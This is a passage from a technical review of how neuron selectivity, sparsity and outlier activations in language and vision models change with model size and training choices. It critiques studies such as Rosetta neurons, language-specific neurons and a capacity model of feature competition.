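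A bigger problem is that the ratio describes the whole population, not individual neurons. If 24% of the top passages are code, 24% of the neurons might have only code in their top 20, or every neuron might have about five code passages and 15 others, in which case no neuron specializes in code. Dravid's team give examples of Rosetta neurons that seem more domain-specific in larger models, which favours the first possibility. A count of the neurons whose top 20 passages all come from one category would be better evidence.

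The shift could also come from selection, as with the rise in selectivity. As a hypothetical example, if 1% of the neurons in every model responded to code and always had a match in the other family, they would make up a tenth of the Rosetta neurons in a small model where 10% of neurons are Rosetta neurons, but half in a large model where only 2% are. The share of all neurons that respond to code would be the same in both models. The random non-Rosetta neurons would not reveal this, because they would include no code neurons at either size. Measuring the share of all neurons, matched or not, that respond mainly to code in each model would help test this explanation.

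### One neuron that finds JavaScript

Dravid and colleagues also tested how narrow a single neuron's subject can be. They chose a Rosetta neuron in Pythia-6.9B whose strongest responses in the Pile were to JavaScript. They used it to pick out JavaScript from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions in six programming languages, where JavaScript accounts for about 6% of the tokens. They averaged the neuron's activation over each function and kept the highest-scoring functions until they had 16 million tokens, the amount of JavaScript in the collection's training data.

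Next, they trained the largest GPT-2 model further on the selected functions and measured its perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on new JavaScript. A perplexity of 3 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens.

| Text for further training | F1 for finding JavaScript | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.73 |
| Random functions | 0.06 | 3.59 |
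| Selected by a non-Rosetta neuron | 0.09 | 3.23 |
| Selected by the Rosetta neuron | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| Selected by the true labels | 1.00 | 3.01 |

The F1 of 0.98 is impressive, especially because the team chose the neuron before using CodeSearchNet. The filters differ less in perplexity. Random functions give 78% of the loss improvement that the true labels give, probably because GPT-2 had seen little code of any kind. The functions selected by the non-Rosetta neuron give 91%, even though most of them are in other languages.

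Two things make a high F1 easier to reach. A JavaScript function has about 275 tokens on average, so averaging over a function hides many errors on single tokens. The collection also has only five other languages, so a neuron that also fired on TypeScript, which is closely related to JavaScript but not in the collection, would score just as well.

The experiment shows that a model of this size can have a neuron with a narrow subject, but not that such neurons become more common with size, because Pythia-160M might have one that does equally well. It is also weak evidence that Rosetta neurons are better filters than other neurons. The team compared only one of each, and they seem to have chosen the Rosetta neuron from the whole model but the other one only from the same layer. Repeating the selection for all six languages at every Pythia size would measure the effect of scale, and it would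 take little compute because computing F1 doesn't require any further training.

### Word detectors, dead neurons and position

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) provide more direct evidence about model size in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Because OPT uses ReLU, each neuron is either exactly zero or active on a given token, and they recorded only whether it was active.

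"Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional" identifies neurons that detect between one and five particular tokens. Such a neuron has to be active at least 95% of the time when one of its tokens appears, and these tokens have to account for at least 95% of its activations. The tokens are usually forms of one word, such as "title", "Title" and "titles". Larger models have more of these token detectors. The largest has 5,351, which together cover more than 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. No single layer covers more than about 1,500, but the total is much higher because each layer mostly detects tokens that earlier layers do not. Larger models also have more detectors for sequences of two or three tokens, with an even wider gap between large and small models.

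This is good evidence that larger models have more neurons with a narrow trigger, because the definition applies to each neuron separately and doesn't require matching neurons between models. But token detectors make up only about 0.2% of OPT-66B's roughly 2.4 million neurons. A narrow trigger also doesn't always mean a rare subject. One of the detectors responds to "he" and "him", which appear in nearly every kind of prose.

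More than 80% of the detectors have output weights that point away from the tokens they detect. Voita and colleagues conclude that these neurons help remove the current word from the residual stream while the model prepares to predict the next one.

Many neurons in the first half of the network never fired on more than 20 million tokens of varied text. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70% of neurons were dead in this sense, and smaller models had fewer dead neurons. These neurons might be useless, or they might respond to patterns so rare that none occurred in the sample, in which case they would have the narrowest subjects in the model. A neuron that fires on average once in 100 million tokens would stay silent through 20 million about 82% of the time, if its activations are independent. One could test this explanation by running much more text through each model and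 counting how many dead neurons eventually fire.

Some neurons fire according to a token's position in the text, whatever the text is about. In models below 6.7 billion parameters, the most common type is precisely tuned, with each neuron responding to a regular series of position ranges, but the larger models have no neurons of this type. In the second layer of the 125-million-parameter model, ten of these neurons together cover every position. Voita's team suggest that larger models rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. Training may matter as well as size. When the team trained their own 125-million-parameter model, these neurons were present after 300,000 batches of text but not after 150,000.

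The 350-million-parameter OPT model is an exception to several of these trends. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not confined to a few tokens as those of the other models are. Unlike the others, it applies normalization after each attention and MLP layer instead of before. This also complicates the document-type study, because the Rosetta neurons of Pythia-410M are those that match neurons in this OPT model. If the results for Pythia-410M are out of line with those for the other sizes, the OPT model's design may be the cause.

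### Neurons for particular languages

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, measured how often each neuron is active on text in each of seven languages. They rescaled these frequencies so that they add up to 1 and computed their entropy:

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the rescaled frequency for language k. The entropy is 0 if a neuron is active in only one language, 0.69 if it is equally active in two, and 1.95 if it is equally active in all seven. The team counted the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy as language-specific, after excluding neurons that are seldom active in any language. Switching off the neurons for one language mainly harmed the model's predictions in that language, but also did some harm in related languages.

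They applied this method to Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The method always labels 1% of a model's neurons as language-specific, so the number of these neurons grows in proportion to the total. In the largest model, that is about 23,000 of about 2.3 million neurons.

Tang and colleagues report that neurons in larger models tend to serve a single language instead of two or more. They infer this from the pattern of damage from switching neurons off. But sharing between languages is still common in the largest model. The counts for the seven languages add up to about 34,500, so the average language-specific neuron belongs to 1.5 languages. Comparing this average across the three sizes would show whether sharing declines as models grow.

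Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024), in *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, selected a fixed number of neurons instead of a fixed share. For each language, they took the 1,000 neurons whose high activation best indicates that a text is in that language and the 1,000 whose low activation does. They studied eight models from about 560 million to 13 billion parameters and found these neurons mostly in the first and last few layers at every size.

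The team also made models write in a chosen language more often by fixing these 2,000 neurons at the values they typically take for that language. On average over six languages, this raised the share of texts in the chosen language from 9% to 88% in the smallest XGLM model, but only from 15% to 36% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. These results don't show that language neurons matter less in larger models, because the 2,000 neurons were a smaller share of the Llama model (0.15%, compared with 0.9% of the XGLM model, by a count that includes units outside the MLP layers) and the Llama model's training text was about 90% English.

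Later studies have mostly kept the practice of choosing in advance what share of neurons to select. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) selects 1% of neurons for languages and 1% for cultures. In *Language Arithmetics* (2025), the number of French neurons in Llama 3.1 rises from 269 to 1,786 when the chosen share goes from 1% to 5%, so such a count means little by itself.

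*The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) reports that a larger proportion of neurons serve several languages in later generations of models. This is a trend towards broader neurons, but across generations rather than sizes, and newer models differ from older ones in much more than their number of neurons.

### Neurons for particular functions

Some neurons have a narrow function but no subject, such as the GPT-2 neuron described earlier that makes the model's predictions less certain. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. These neurons lengthen the residual stream vector in directions that barely affect the token scores, so the final normalization step shrinks the parts that favour particular tokens. The scores move closer together but mostly stay in the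 same order, so the model becomes less confident without changing its prediction.

To test this, the team fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in loss, first letting the normalization factor adjust and then holding it fixed. Holding the factor fixed made no significant difference for random neurons, but it removed much of the effect on loss for entropy neurons.

The team found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma and Llama 2 models of up to 7 billion parameters. They also found neurons that push predictions towards or away from the overall frequency of each token in the training text. These results don't show whether either kind of neuron is more common in larger models.

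Later work doesn't give comparable counts either. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) uses ten entropy neurons per model. The criteria for finding them may also need to change from one model to another. Entropy neurons in GPT-2 have unusually large output weights, but *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that those in Llama 3 8B have smaller weights than other neurons.

Research on hallucination, in which a model makes up false answers, is an exception because it does not fix the number of neurons in advance. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to predict from neuron activity whether an answer is false. A penalty during training sets the weights of most neurons to zero, so the classifier uses only the rest.

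| Models | Share in the smaller model | Share in the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7B and 24B | 0.35 per thousand | 0.01 per thousand |
| Llama, 8B and 70B | 0.02 per thousand | 0.01 per thousand |
| Gemma, 4B and 27B | 0.10 per thousand | 0.18 per thousand |

The share falls in two families and rises in the third, and the fall in Llama could be mostly rounding. The shares are also unstable, because when several neurons carry nearly the same information, this kind of penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and small details of the data can determine which one it keeps. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirms that such classifiers can detect hallucination. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3 4B had correlations stronger than 0.7 with other neurons, and resampling the data often changed which neurons the classifier used.

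The evidence is also mixed on how broad a subject these neurons cover. Gao and colleagues trained their classifier on general trivia and found that it also worked on biomedical questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found much poorer transfer between six domains, including law, finance and science. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their classifiers averaged 0.78 in the domain they were built for and 0.56 in the others. Neurons that seem to signal hallucination in general may therefore be specific to one kind of question. The drop occurred in all five models they tested, but the models' range of 3 to 8 billion parameters is too narrow to show whether the neurons become more specific with size.

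## Do firing rates and extreme activations depend on size or on training choices?

Training choices affected firing rates more than size did in studies that compared them. In one set of language models, changing the activation function changed the share of active neurons about fivefold, while a twelvefold increase in size changed it by less than three percentage points. Researchers have also trained models with up to 52 billion parameters that do not have extreme activations, although these had earlier looked like a result of size.

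### What a firing rate can show

A neuron's firing rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. The activation ratio is the share of neurons that are active on an average token. For a given model and text, the activation ratio equals the average firing rate, because both are the share of all neuron-token pairs in which the neuron is active. In a layer of 3,072 neurons with an activation ratio of 3%, about 92 neurons are active on an average token, and the average neuron fires on 3% of tokens.

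A low firing rate is a coarse form of selectivity, because it doesn't show whether the tokens a neuron fires on have anything in common. A neuron that fired on legal citations, chemical formulas and Polish surnames would be polysemantic, but if each made up 0.1% of a text, it would fire on only 0.3% of tokens. The comma neuron in GPT-2 must fire far more often, yet it responds to one thing. Superposition works best with rare features, so we would expect it to produce polysemantic neurons that seldom fire.

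A change in firing rate is ambiguous. If neurons in a larger model fire half as often, they may respond to half as many features, or to the same number of features that are each half as common.

### The share of active neurons in T5 and ViT

In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) measured the share of neurons that were active in T5, a family of language models, and in the vision transformer ViT. Both used ReLU, so the team counted a neuron as active when its output was not zero. In an untrained network about half the neurons are active, because random weights produce positive and negative values equally often. After training, the share was about 3% in T5-Base, ranging from 1.1% to 12.0% across layers, and 6.3% in ViT-B/16.

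A few neurons that always fire could produce a low ratio if the others never fired. To rule this out, the team recorded each neuron in the first layer of T5-Base on 409,600 tokens. About 93.5% of them fired on fewer than 10% of tokens, and a few fired on about half. None was dead, unlike many neurons in the larger OPT models.

They then varied T5's depth and width separately. In a 32-layer model, many of the middle layers had less than 1% of their neurons active, while no layer of the shallower models went that low. As the MLP layers got wider, the number of active neurons grew more slowly than the width, so the share of active neurons fell.

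We can learn little from these results about what the neurons respond to. When Li and colleagues trained ViT on images with completely random labels, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. Activations also became sparse when they replaced the images with random pixels, which contain no objects or textures. They suspect that training itself lowers activations, and they proved that the first training steps do so in a simplified network.

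### Counting active neurons when none is exactly zero

This way of counting fails for most current language models. Their activation functions, usually GeLU or the similar SiLU, rarely output exactly zero, so nearly every neuron would count as active. Luo, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Sparsing Law*, instead count the neurons that a model can't do without. On each token, neuron i adds a vector n_i to the residual stream. The procedure has four steps:

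1. Choose a threshold and skip every neuron whose n_i is shorter than the threshold.
2. Compute the error, which is the length of the sum of the skipped vectors divided by the length of the layer's full output.
3. Adjust the threshold in each layer until all layers have the same error.
4. Raise this shared error until the model's perplexity on new text is 1% higher than with all neurons.

The activation ratio is the share of neurons that remain. In a ReLU model with 0.8 billion parameters, it was 61% lower than the share of neurons with nonzero activations. More than half of the neurons that fire on a typical token can therefore be left out with almost no loss in performance.

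This kind of ratio measures how many neurons a model needs, which is not quite the same as how many respond. If training makes the model's predictions more sensitive to small contributions from neurons, the ratio will rise even if no neuron responds to anything new.

### More data has opposite effects with ReLU and SiLU

Luo and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, once with ReLU and once with SiLU. The two versions reached similar losses and task scores. As training went on, the activation ratio fell in the ReLU models and rose in the SiLU models. The team fitted a different curve to each kind:

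ReLU: A(D) = exp(−c·D^α + b) + A₀

SiLU: A(D) = A₀ − c/D^α

D is the number of training tokens in billions, and A₀ is the limit that the ratio approaches with unlimited data. The constants A₀, b, c and α differ from model to model. The following values were calculated from the published constants for the smallest and largest of the five sizes:

| Model | 10 billion tokens | 100 billion tokens | Limit |
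|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 billion parameters | 7.9% | 6.7% | 6.1% |
| ReLU, 1.2 billion parameters | 9.8% | 9.2% | 7.8% |
| SiLU, 0.1 billion parameters | 37.5% | 39.8% | 40.9% |
| SiLU, 1.2 billion parameters | 32.4% | 37.6% | 38.2% |

The activation function has by far the largest effect in this table, and it also determines whether more training raises or lowers the ratio.

The apparent effect of size depends on when in training it is measured. With SiLU, the larger model's activation ratio is 5.1 points below the smaller one's after 10 billion tokens, but only 2.7 points below it at the limit. The team found that smaller models approach their limits faster. Comparing models at a fixed number of tokens, as with the Pythia models, can therefore mix the effect of size with that of being at an earlier stage of training. Comparing models at the same loss would not fully solve this, because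 the activation ratio keeps changing after the loss has almost levelled off.

The fitted curve has the same form at each model size, but its constants change. For ReLU, the exponent α increases at every step in size, from 0.10 in the smallest model to 1.33 at 1.2 billion parameters. We therefore can't predict how quickly the ratio will fall in a large model from the curve for a small one.

Developers can also set the ratio on purpose. *ProSparse* (2024) describes a method that replaces a model's activation function with ReLU and trains the model with a gradually increasing penalty on activity. This left about 11% of neurons active in Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and about 12% in the much smaller MiniCPM-1B. The resulting models performed comparably to the originals.

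### Shape and size

The limits A₀ change little with size. From the smallest model to the largest, they are 6.1%, 6.7%, 6.9%, 7.2% and 7.8% for ReLU, and they fall from 40.9% to 38.2% for SiLU. Luo and colleagues describe the dependence on size as weak.

They then trained a sixth ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters, on nearly 800 billion tokens. A straight line fitted to the first five limits against the logarithm of model size predicts a limit of about 8.1% for this model. The actual fit gave 6.5%. The limit had risen with size across the first five models, but the trend did not continue to the sixth, so "weakly related to size" was the better forecast.

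This seems to contradict the finding that larger T5 models are sparser, but the two sets of models were scaled up differently. Luo's team kept the width-to-depth ratio (the dimension of the residual stream divided by the number of layers) nearly constant, between 48 and 56. To test the effect of this ratio, they trained 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU models with nine width-to-depth ratios. The limiting activation ratio increased linearly with the width-to-depth ratio up to about 114, then stayed around 8%. At this size, deep, narrow models were therefore sparser than shallow, wide ones.

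Li and colleagues varied T5's size by adding only layers or only neurons, so its shape changed too. Some of the apparent effect of size in their results may therefore be an effect of shape. The different ways of counting active neurons could also contribute.

Luo's team found that firing rates have similar distributions at all model sizes, except in the first and last layers, and that most of 71,549 tokens activate a similar share of neurons in small and large models. From this they draw a stronger conclusion, that neurons specialize in much the same way at every size. They rightly label this an assumption, because two neurons that both fire on 1% of tokens can respond to very different numbers of features. Similar firing rates are therefore compatible with the polarization that Dravid and colleagues report.

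### Newer models and mixtures of experts

Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, tested trained models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen2.5 families. For each token, they kept the largest activations, ignoring sign, until these added up to a fraction p of the layer's total, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the activations are 5, 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 and p is 0.8, they keep the first two and set the other 60% to zero. Critical sparsity is the largest share of activations they can set to zero while the model retains at least 99% of its accuracy on a set of tasks.

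Critical sparsity tends to rise with model size, but other factors also affect it. The team attributes some of the deviations from this trend, especially in Qwen2.5, to changes in model shape between sizes. Luo's team had also found slightly lower activation ratios in larger SiLU models, so the two studies agree on the direction of the trend.

The tasks may exaggerate the trend. Models generally tolerate more sparsity on tasks where their accuracy is high, and larger models have higher accuracy on the same tasks. Critical sparsity could therefore rise with model size even if neuron specialization stayed the same. Measuring the rise in loss on ordinary text, as Luo's team did, would avoid part of this problem.

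Training also affects how much sparsity a model tolerates. Among the larger Gemma 3 models, those further trained to follow instructions tolerate more sparsity than those without this training, although their architecture is the same. LLaDA-8B, which has the Llama 3 architecture but was trained to fill in masked text instead of predicting the next token, tolerated slightly more sparsity than Llama 3.1 8B on three tasks.

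In a mixture-of-experts model, the activation ratio depends on what counts as a neuron. Such a model replaces each MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight per token. If a neuron is one coordinate in one expert, as seems natural, then at least 93.75% of a layer's neurons are inactive on every token by design. Suppose 40% of the neurons in the chosen experts were active. The ratio would be 40% for those experts but 2.5% for the whole layer.

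Szatkowski and colleagues treated each expert as a separate network and found critical sparsity at least comparable to that of ordinary models, with large differences between experts in the same layer. This per-expert measurement is more useful for judging what training does, because the ratio for the whole layer mostly reflects the router. A low ratio for the whole layer does not mean that individual neurons have become more selective.

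### Outlier dimensions

In some language models, a few coordinates of the residual stream have values far larger than the rest. These outlier dimensions are not MLP neurons, so they are not evidence about neuron selectivity, but the dispute over their cause shows how a trend with model size can be misleading.

Extreme activations attracted attention because they interfere with quantization, which saves memory by rounding a model's numbers. A simple 8-bit method rounds every number in a group to the nearest multiple of 1/127 of the group's largest value. Raising that largest value from 3.5 to 60 widens the gap between multiples from about 0.03 to about 0.47, so every value within about 0.24 of zero becomes zero.

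Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, counted a coordinate as an outlier dimension if it reached a magnitude of at least 6 in a quarter of the layers and at 6% of token positions. They examined ten models from OpenAI, Meta and the research group EleutherAI. The six largest were:

| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.3 billion | 15.9 | 4 | 64% |
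| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 1.5 billion | 21.0 | 2 | 41% |
| Meta | 2.7 billion | 14.4 | 5 | 52% |
| GPT-J (EleutherAI) | 6.0 billion | 13.8 | 6 | 62% |
| Meta | 6.7 billion | 13.3 | 6 | 100% |
| Meta | 13 billion | 12.5 | 7 | 100% |

Setting these few coordinates to zero raised the models' perplexity by 600% to 1,000%, while removing seven random coordinates raised it by about 0.1%.

The paper describes a sudden shift between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, when outliers spread to every layer. But the 6-billion-parameter model, GPT-J, and Meta's 6.7-billion-parameter model come from different families. Within Meta's family, the shift occurs somewhere between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, and there is no model in between to show how sudden it is.

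Dettmers and colleagues suggested that size is one of several causes, along with factors such as the amount and quality of training data. Across the ten models, the number of outlier dimensions never falls as perplexity improves, but its relation to size is irregular. GPT-2 has half as many as the slightly smaller Meta model, which predicts text better. The share of layers affected follows perplexity less consistently, dropping from 64% to 52% between two Meta models even though perplexity improves.

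Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, tested some of the other possible causes directly. They repeatedly trained a 6-billion-parameter model from scratch, keeping the architecture fixed while varying weight decay (a penalty on large weights), dropout, a cap on gradient size, and the 16-bit number format used in training. Without the gradient cap, 8-bit rounding reduced average task performance by 1.36% when weight decay was weak and by 0.09% when it was strong. The largest loss, 1.73%, came with fp16, which covers a narrower range of values than bf16. An otherwise identical model trained with bf16 lost no performance.

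The team then used their best settings for models of up to 52 billion parameters. Across three tasks, rounding reduced the 52-billion-parameter model's performance by 0.01%. For OPT-66B, the closest OPT model in size, Dettmers had reported a drop of about 42%.

This is convincing evidence that size does not make the problem inevitable. It does not show what went wrong in OPT, because even the worst of the 6-billion-parameter versions lost less than 2%, and the team did not vary the architecture. The link to outliers is also weak. No version had an outlier dimension by Dettmers's definition, not even those that rounding harmed most. Ahmadian and colleagues then lowered the threshold from 6 to 4.2, just enough to find one outlier dimension in their fully trained 410-million-parameter model. At that threshold, the 6-billion-parameter model with the same settings had none.

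Models in one family usually share a training recipe, so a smooth trend within the family shows what size does under that recipe. Another recipe may give a different trend or none. This applies to the rise in kurtosis and the shift towards code in Pythia, and a difference in recipe may explain why the Rosetta law fails in DINOv3. Finding the same trend in a few families reduces this doubt but does not remove it, since outlier dimensions had appeared in models from three organizations before anyone trained large models without them. Training the same sizes under two recipes, as suggested earlier for DINOv3, would be a stronger test of any such trend.

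## Why would selectivity depend on model size?

The most developed explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons, and a larger network can give more of the important features their own neuron. Dravid and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical model in which the number of Rosetta neurons grows as a sublinear power law while their average selectivity rises. But the model allows a neuron to become purer without limit. If there is any fixed limit, the sublinear growth eventually disappears. Other theories explain why larger networks learn more, but most make no predictions about single neurons.

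### How features compete

In the toy networks of Elhage's group, some features got a dimension to themselves, some shared, and the network dropped the rest. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, worked out which features end up in which group. They define the capacity of feature i as

C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

where W_i is the vector that represents feature i and the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Capacity is 1 if W_i is at right angles to every other feature's vector, and it falls as the overlaps grow. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, each feature has a capacity of 0.4, which adds up to 2. The total can never exceed the number of dimensions.

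A network that minimizes its loss should allocate this capacity where it helps most. If a little extra capacity reduces the loss more for one feature than for another, moving capacity from the second to the first lowers the total loss. At the optimum, a little extra capacity therefore reduces the loss equally for all features that share dimensions. A very important feature reaches a capacity of 1 before its gain drops to this shared level, and a very unimportant feature gets no capacity because even the first bit would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

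Scherlis and colleagues solved this problem exactly for a small network that squares its activations. Each feature has an importance v, a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average of its fourth power, k, is high for sparse features. Features with v above a threshold λ each get a full dimension, those with v between 2λ/(k − 1) and λ share dimensions, and those with v below 2λ/(k − 1) get none.

For example, a feature that is +a or −a equally often on 10% of inputs, and zero on the rest, has k = 10. Such features share if their importance is between 22% and 100% of λ. If they are nonzero on only 1% of inputs, k is 100 and the lower limit falls to 2%. When k is 3 or less, no features share.

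Adding dimensions lowers λ, so some features that used to share get their own dimension, and some that the network used to ignore begin to share. This is a good reason to expect more dedicated dimensions in larger networks, but it doesn't explain why their share would fall. If importance follows a power law and the supply of features never runs out, the formula for C_i in the solved network implies that the number of features with a full dimension grows in direct proportion to the total. (The paper does not draw this conclusion.)

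Capacity also doesn't describe single neurons, because rotating all the vectors leaves it unchanged. A feature can have a capacity of 1 and still be spread evenly over a hundred neurons. Scherlis and colleagues mention such rotations as another cause of polysemanticity but do not study them.

### From feature importance to a power law

Dravid's team replaces capacity with an isolation score, s, computed for the neuron most devoted to a feature. The score is the neuron's variance from that feature divided by its variance from everything else, so a score of 3 means that three quarters of the neuron's variance comes from the feature. Unlike capacity, isolation describes single neurons and has no upper limit.

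The capacity model ranks features by importance, r = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives the feature of rank r an importance of

w_r = r^(−β)

with β above 1, so that the total importance is finite. With β = 2, the tenth feature is a hundredth as important as the first. A network with N neurons represents more than N features, so they can't all have their own neuron. The model assumes that training allocates isolation as if to maximize

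Σ w_r log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

where κ is a constant. The solution takes five steps:

1. At the best allocation, a little extra isolation must be worth the same for every feature that has any. The derivative of w_r log(1 + s_r) is w_r / (1 + s_r), so this ratio is the same for all of them.
2. Let r0 be the rank at which isolation reaches zero. The ratio there is r0^(−β), which gives s_r = (r0/r)^β − 1 for features up to r0. All later features have zero isolation.
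3. Adding up s_r over all ranks gives a total that grows roughly as r0^β. The total must equal κN, so r0 grows as N^(1/β).
4. Suppose that a feature produces a Rosetta neuron if its isolation is at least some threshold τ. This is true up to rank r0 / (1 + τ)^(1/β), which is a fixed fraction of r0. The number of Rosetta neurons therefore also grows as N^(1/β), which is sublinear because β is above 1.
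5. These features use nearly the whole budget, so their average isolation is roughly N divided by their number, and it grows as N^((β−1)/β). The isolation left for other features grows only as N^(1/β). Divided among nearly N neurons, it shrinks towards zero.

The fourth step requires relating isolation to matching. If a feature has isolation s in both networks, and each network mixes the minor features in its own way, the correlation between the two neurons is s / (1 + s). An isolation threshold of 3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.75.

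### Where the logarithm and the budget come from

The logarithm comes from information theory. When a feature with a variance of 1 is estimated from its neuron alone, the neuron's other contents act as noise with a variance of 1/s. If the feature and the noise are both normally distributed, the best estimate leaves a variance of 1/(1 + s), and the entropy of the feature's value falls by ½ log(1 + s). Raising s from 0 to 1 halves the remaining variance, but raising it from 100 to 101 reduces it by only 1%. Because of these diminishing returns, the network doesn't devote all its resources to its most important feature.

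The budget comes from a limit on activity. The team assumes that the average variance per neuron stays bounded as networks grow, which normalization tends to ensure, so the total variance is at most proportional to N. Every neuron also has fixed background noise. A feature's isolation can't exceed its variance in its neuron divided by this noise, so the sum of all isolation scores is also at most proportional to N.

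The polysemantic background is an assumption of the model, not a result. Spreading a feature over many neurons does not improve the objective, so the objective does not explain why a network would store such features. The model includes them because it defines its list of features as those the network represents.

### A worked example

The following example is not in the preprint. With β = 2 and κ = 1, the budget becomes (r0 − 1)² = N, so r0 = 1 + √N. The detection threshold is 3.

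| | 10,000 neurons | 1,000,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff rank r0 | 101 | 1,001 |
| Rosetta neurons | about 50 | about 500 |
| Share of the network | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Isolation of the tenth feature | about 101 | about 10,019 |
| Mean isolation of Rosetta neurons | about 200 | about 2,000 |
| Median isolation of Rosetta neurons | about 15 | about 15 |
| Mean leftover isolation per other neuron | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

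These numbers come from treating rank as continuous, as the preprint does. Adding up whole features instead gives about 39 and 390 Rosetta neurons, which is still a tenfold increase.

The mean isolation rises tenfold, but the median doesn't change. Each existing Rosetta neuron becomes much purer, while the larger network also adds many new ones that barely pass the threshold. Except for a few of the highest-scoring neurons, the distribution of isolation scores among Rosetta neurons is the same at every size. This is true for any β, because a feature's isolation depends only on its rank relative to r0.

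This complicates the evidence for polarization from vision models, where the share of Rosetta neurons that GPT-5.4 judged monosemantic rose with size. The team presents this rise as confirmation of the capacity model, but the capacity model predicts a constant share if the verdict depends on isolation in the same way at every size. With a cutoff of 15, for example, half of the Rosetta neurons would count as monosemantic in both networks above. The measured rise therefore seems to need another explanation.

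The language result fits better, because it is a mean. The median kurtosis would show whether the typical Rosetta neuron changes.

### What the simulation tests

The team also tested the model on pairs of simulated networks with between 1,024 and 131,072 neurons, for six values of β from 1.5 to 3. The main runs had four features per neuron. Each feature with positive isolation received one neuron, which mixed it with random other features and noise in the proportions set by the formula. The two networks in each pair had different mixtures but were given the same feature values on 10,000 inputs.

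When the team ran its usual matching procedure on these pairs, the number of matches grew with an exponent close to 1/β. Changing the number of inputs, the number of features or the budget shifted the exponent by only about 0.05. Average isolation rose for the matched neurons and fell for the rest, both at about the predicted rates.

The simulation shows that mutual nearest-neighbour matching can recover the power law if networks have the isolation scores that the theory predicts. This is useful because the matching rule has no minimum correlation. But the simulation can't show that trained networks have these scores, because the researchers built them into it. It also gives each isolated feature just one neuron, so it doesn't reproduce the crowding that could hide matches in real networks.

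A stronger test would be to train small networks on artificial data with known feature importances and then measure the isolation scores. The team says an important next step is to derive the effect from training itself.

### Weak points of the capacity model

The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 imply a β between about 1.4 and 2, but the preprint does not measure β independently. Every exponent between 0 and 1 corresponds to some β above 1, so the agreement with the measured exponents does not test the model. The model effectively predicts only that the count grows sublinearly and that mean isolation rises.

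The relation between β and the exponent also depends on the choice of a logarithm. If training instead minimizes the squared error of the estimate, as in many toy models of superposition, the value of isolating a feature is w_r × s_r / (1 + s_r), and the same reasoning gives s_r = (r0/r)^(β/2) − 1. A β of 4 now produces exactly the isolation scores that a β of 2 produced before, so we can't tell which version is right by counting Rosetta neurons. Under the squared-error version, the measured exponents imply a β between about 2.9 and 4.

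The logarithm causes another problem. If we put the solution for β = 2 back into the objective, the total value is

2(ln r0 − 1 + 1/r0)

This is about 7.3 for 10,000 neurons, 11.8 for a million and 16.4 for 100 million. Every hundredfold increase in size adds about 4.6, without any ceiling. Real loss curves flatten as they approach a floor, so the model as written does not yield the scaling law for loss. It fails because it treats every feature as a continuous quantity that a network can always represent more precisely. A feature such as "this is JavaScript" is either present or absent, so it carries at most one bit of information. The squared-error version does not have this problem, and with β = 4 its remaining error falls roughly as 1/N.

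A more serious weakness is that isolation has no limit. In the version of the example that counts whole features, the most important feature uses about 60% of the budget. Its neuron would then need at least 60% of the total variance that the model allows across all neurons, even in a network with a million of them. The preprint's assumption permits this because it limits only the average variance per neuron.

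If each neuron's variance has a fixed limit too, isolation has a ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 99, meaning that the feature accounts for 99% of the neuron's variance. The example then gives about 280 Rosetta neurons in the small network and about 28,000 in the large one, or 2.8% of the network in both cases. With a higher ceiling, the percentage still levels off, but only once networks are large enough for their top features to reach that ceiling. The sublinear law therefore holds only if the purest neurons keep taking up a large part of the network's total variance as networks grow. Researchers could check this by comparing the variance of the most selective neurons with that of the whole network at each size.

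The capacity model also assumes that isolating a feature in one neuron reduces the loss, which is much of what a theory of selectivity should explain. The matrix W_out combines all of a layer's neurons, so a feature can be recovered from a weighted sum of many impure ones. Bau's team showed an extreme case of this by rotating a layer without any loss of accuracy. The nonlinearity φ does create some pressure to isolate features in single neurons, but we don't know how strong it is.

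Finally, the model has no variable for how a network was trained. It predicts a power law for any network whose features follow the assumed distribution, so it can't explain why the law fails in DINOv3.

### Superposition and the loss

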